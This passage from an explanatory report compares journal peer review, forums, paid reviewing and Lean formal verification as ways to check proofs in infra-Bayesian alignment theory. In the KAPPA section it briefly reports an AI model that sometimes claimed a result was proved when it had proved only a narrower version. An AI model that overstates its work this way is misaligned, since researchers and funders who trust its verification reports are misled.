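A specialist can still learn a lot from 12 pages. COLT asks for enough proof detail in the main text to convince reviewers, and an experienced learning theorist can often tell whether a method could produce a bound of the stated form. This kind of reading is more likely to catch a false theorem than a faulty proof of a true one.

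The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), where Kosoy published the bandit paper, asks its referees whether a paper makes a "significant, technically correct contribution". This question is one item on a checklist that also covers goals, clarity and related work, and referees need only address as many items as practical. In its guidelines, JMLR does not mention appendices or ask for a line-by-line check.

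Long papers are a problem for journals too. JMLR warns in its *Information for Authors* that papers of more than 35 pages take longer to review, and that it may reject them if it can't find an editor and reviewers. It found referees for Kosoy's 75-page bandit paper and published it after about eight months. A journal's slower schedule lets a referee ask for a missing argument and then read the revision. Someone is therefore more likely to have worked through the proofs in the bandit paper than those in the conference papers, but outsiders can't confirm this because the referees' reports are private.

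Neither COLT nor JMLR publishes figures on how often its referees miss errors. Counting corrections would underestimate the rate, because a correction appears only if someone later finds the mistake. Published papers can contain errors. Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, tested proof-checking software on three published statistics papers, each with an error that a public correction later identified. Wang needed papers with known errors, so these three can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

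### What forums do better, and what they lack

A forum can be much faster. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, pointed out that forum readers respond within hours or days, and that the people most interested in a piece of work come forward themselves, so an editor doesn't have to guess who they are. Authors can also correct a post when someone finds a mistake, and later readers can follow the discussion that led to the change.

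Forums have no page limit. In 2020, Appel and Kosoy could publish five posts of proofs without having to fit the main ideas into 12 pages or wait for an editor to find willing referees. This was an advantage for a new theory with unfamiliar definitions.

A referee who agrees to review a paper owes the editor a report by a set date, but forum readers have no duty to check a proof and can stop partway without telling anyone. If a post of proofs has no comments, a later reader cannot tell whether people checked it and found no errors or whether nobody read it. Even an accepted correction may never be added to the text, as with Gelb's post on credal sets.

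Checking a proof is also poorly rewarded. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the founders of a new journal, calls peer review "a crucial public good". Every later reader benefits from the week one person spends checking a proof, but on a forum that person may get a few votes for a comment saying the proof is fine. Unless someone writes such a comment, nobody certifies that the proof is correct.

### Paid reviewers and public summaries

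Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel tried to combine the strengths of forums and journals. In 2024 they helped run ILIAD, an AI alignment conference in Berkeley with about 120 participants, and in April 2025 they announced the first issue of its proceedings, with nine workshop papers. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, which the organisers assigned at random.

The organisers were satisfied with the overall quality of the papers, but the process had taken more than eight months, and Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel thought two should be the maximum. People had often reviewed work outside their expertise, and it had been hard to apply a consistent standard. Random assignment makes proofs especially hard to check, because a reviewer from another field may not recognise which steps are difficult.

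For the proceedings of the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, the organisers instead offered to pay reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a "reviewer abstract", a public summary that one reviewer writes for each accepted paper. In April 2026 the Alignment Journal, a new venue that grew out of these experiments, put the cost at about $850 a paper for an average of two and a half reviews. Reviewers had sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors' replies, and there had been very little conflict over the abstracts. The organisers had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the payments.

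Reviewer abstracts contain more information than an acceptance alone. In one, Daniel Herrmann wrote that a paper's theorems relied on strong assumptions that needed careful scrutiny, and that readers who expected novel mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic". An anonymous reviewer of another paper described its main result as a useful but fairly straightforward extension of known ones. Comments like these would help a grantmaker who, like Habryka, can't judge the mathematics without help.

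The abstracts are less helpful for judging whether a proof is correct. Reviewers are asked for caveats, strengths, weaknesses and a comparison with earlier work, but not for a list of the proofs they checked, and none of the three abstracts that the journal reproduced includes one. A reviewer could fix this by adding a sentence saying, for example, that they checked the first theorem in full but only skimmed the appendix for the second.

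The Alignment Journal will accept papers mainly for their correctness, insight and value to alignment researchers. Under its correctness criterion, "proofs must be true". It also welcomes counterexamples and refutations of published results. Researchers will be able to nominate themselves to review a paper, as on a forum, but an editor will decide whether they are qualified. Reviewers will be anonymous at first, and if the journal accepts the paper, it will normally publish their names.

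In April 2026 the founders planned to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000. They suggested a basic fee of $100 plus $20 a page, excluding appendices. The fee would double for an excellent review, and there would be bonuses for speed and for writing the abstract. For a paper like Appel and Kosoy's, with 13 pages of explanation and 70 pages of proofs in appendices, the basic fee would be $360, compared with $1,760 if every page counted. A reviewer would therefore earn nothing extra for reading the proofs unless an editor rated the review as excellent. The founders called the formula a starting point and expected to adjust it.

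They also planned to give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, costing $30 to $50 per paper. Reviewers would see it only after writing their own reports, so that it didn't influence them all in the same direction. COLT, by contrast, forbids its reviewers to share submissions with a language model. It is hard to know how far to trust such reports. Shah notes in *AI meets Peer Review* that researchers often test AI reviewers by how well they predict past human scores, which are subjective and biased, so a tool could do well on that test and still miss the errors that human referees miss.

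Vanessa Kosoy is one of the journal's senior editors. This could help the journal find suitable referees for an infra-Bayesian paper, but someone else would have to handle her own submissions. The journal and CORAL also share a funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $170,000 for the journal in 2026, with $98,000 coming from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and $72,000 from the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz. Another fund paid for most of the journal's first year. Acceptance there would give outsiders less independent evidence about Kosoy's work than acceptance by JMLR would.

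As of its latest announcement, the journal was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It did not mention any infra-Bayesian papers in the announcement, and none of the three ODYSSEY papers it used as examples is about the theory.

Kosoy reportedly thought that only three people fully understood the 2020 sequence, so even with better pay and matching, an editor might struggle to find a qualified reader outside the programme. A proof-checking program doesn't need a specialist's understanding of the theory.

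### What a computer can certify

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Most users build on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that covers most undergraduate mathematics and a good deal more.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day about 590 days to finish. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

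The certification had four parts. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was in Mathlib before the proof appeared. Dozens of people reported that the code compiled without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separate checking programs accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of them took less than 28 minutes.

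The length of a proof therefore no longer rules out checking it, but people must still check that the theorem means what they think it means. Xena's blog post about Lean, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's last theorem. The code states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof.

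A misstatement is more dangerous when it makes a theorem easier to prove. Suppose someone writes a Lean version of the coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6 but accidentally swaps the limits, requiring the chance to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.3. No distribution meets both conditions, so the credal set is empty. Lean will accept a proof that a bet on heads always wins under every distribution in the set, because an empty set contains no counterexample.

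Lean code may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena counted around 38 theorems, out of about 290 with code, for which the code did not even state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper had Lean code could easily have assumed so.

The checking program could contain a mistake too. In 2026, AI systems found several bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that users guard against this by running several checkers, hoping they don't share the same bug. Relying on two human readers requires the same assumption of independence, but programmers can do more to make it true. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction,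 as long as standard set theory is consistent. A second version in another programming language protects against faults in the software that runs the first.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman wrote that he believed results verified in Lean, but that this was basically an appeal to authority until he had studied them himself. Formal verification also doesn't help a funder judge a theorem's novelty, importance or relevance to alignment.

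### Prospects for a Lean version of infra-Bayesianism

Web and news searches found no Lean version of any infra-Bayesian theorem, but they did not cover code repositories, where someone could have posted one without announcing it. The searches also found no AI-assisted check of the theory's proofs, though authors can run such checks privately without reporting them.

Formal verification takes much less effort than it used to. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports that in early 2026 he and a colleague used AI to put two of their joint papers into Lean within a month. More than a dozen other mathematicians in their field have since verified their own papers. Taylor had little programming experience, but about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that the Lean versions of his papers were correct. Formal verification is still less common in fields closer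 to Kosoy's. In September, Coretto (2026) wrote in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* that such tools were not yet standard in statistical theory.

Wang's KAPPA software is designed for papers of that kind. AI agents translate a paper's own proofs into Lean, and other agents review the translation. Each result gets one of four verdicts: verified, verified assuming that certain cited or unproved claims are true, faulty at a stated point, or unfinished. KAPPA checked the uncorrected versions of the three statistics papers and found the known error at the right step every time, along with other problems that Wang confirmed by hand. When the same AI model worked with Lean but without KAPPA's procedures, it sometimes reported a result as proved after proving only a narrower version.

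Three papers are a small test, but they resemble Kosoy and Appel's refereed papers more than the Riemann hypothesis does. The "conditional" verdict would suit those papers, because they rely on theorems from probability and learning theory that may not be in Mathlib. A checker could list those theorems as assumptions and verify the rest.

The definitions would need more human attention, because the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, whereas a formal version of infra-Bayesianism would probably need new definitions of credal sets, infradistributions and robust regret. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) describes some of the groundwork, which is Lean code for rules that assign a probability distribution to each input. Policies assign probabilities to actions in the same way. Kosoy and Appel could say whether the new definitions captured what they meant, and an outsider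 could compare them with the published text. For the 2020 sequence, the outsider would first have to choose a version, because Appel and Kosoy changed the definition of an infradistribution that December.

Writing the proofs in Lean would also make explicit the reasoning that authors leave to the reader. Gelb has already done some of this work by hand. *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets* expands an argument from the 2020 sequence. Gelb also proves there that when a series of policies converges to a limiting policy, their sets of possible outcome distributions converge to the limiting policy's set. Each set has one distribution for each environment the agent might be in. Two policies that agree for the first T steps give the same probabilities to events in those steps. Later events can change the averages in the proof by at most γ^T, where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9 and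 T is 100, that is less than 0.00003. The distributions therefore converge in any given environment.

Gelb then concludes in a single step that the whole sets converge. Convergence in each environment is not enough to show this. For comparison, the powers of any number from 0 up to but not including 1 shrink towards 0, but the set of all nth powers of such numbers stretches from 0 almost to 1, however large n is. Gelb's step is valid because the limit γ^T is the same in every environment. A specialist would probably supply that reason without noticing, but Lean would reject the step until someone wrote it down.
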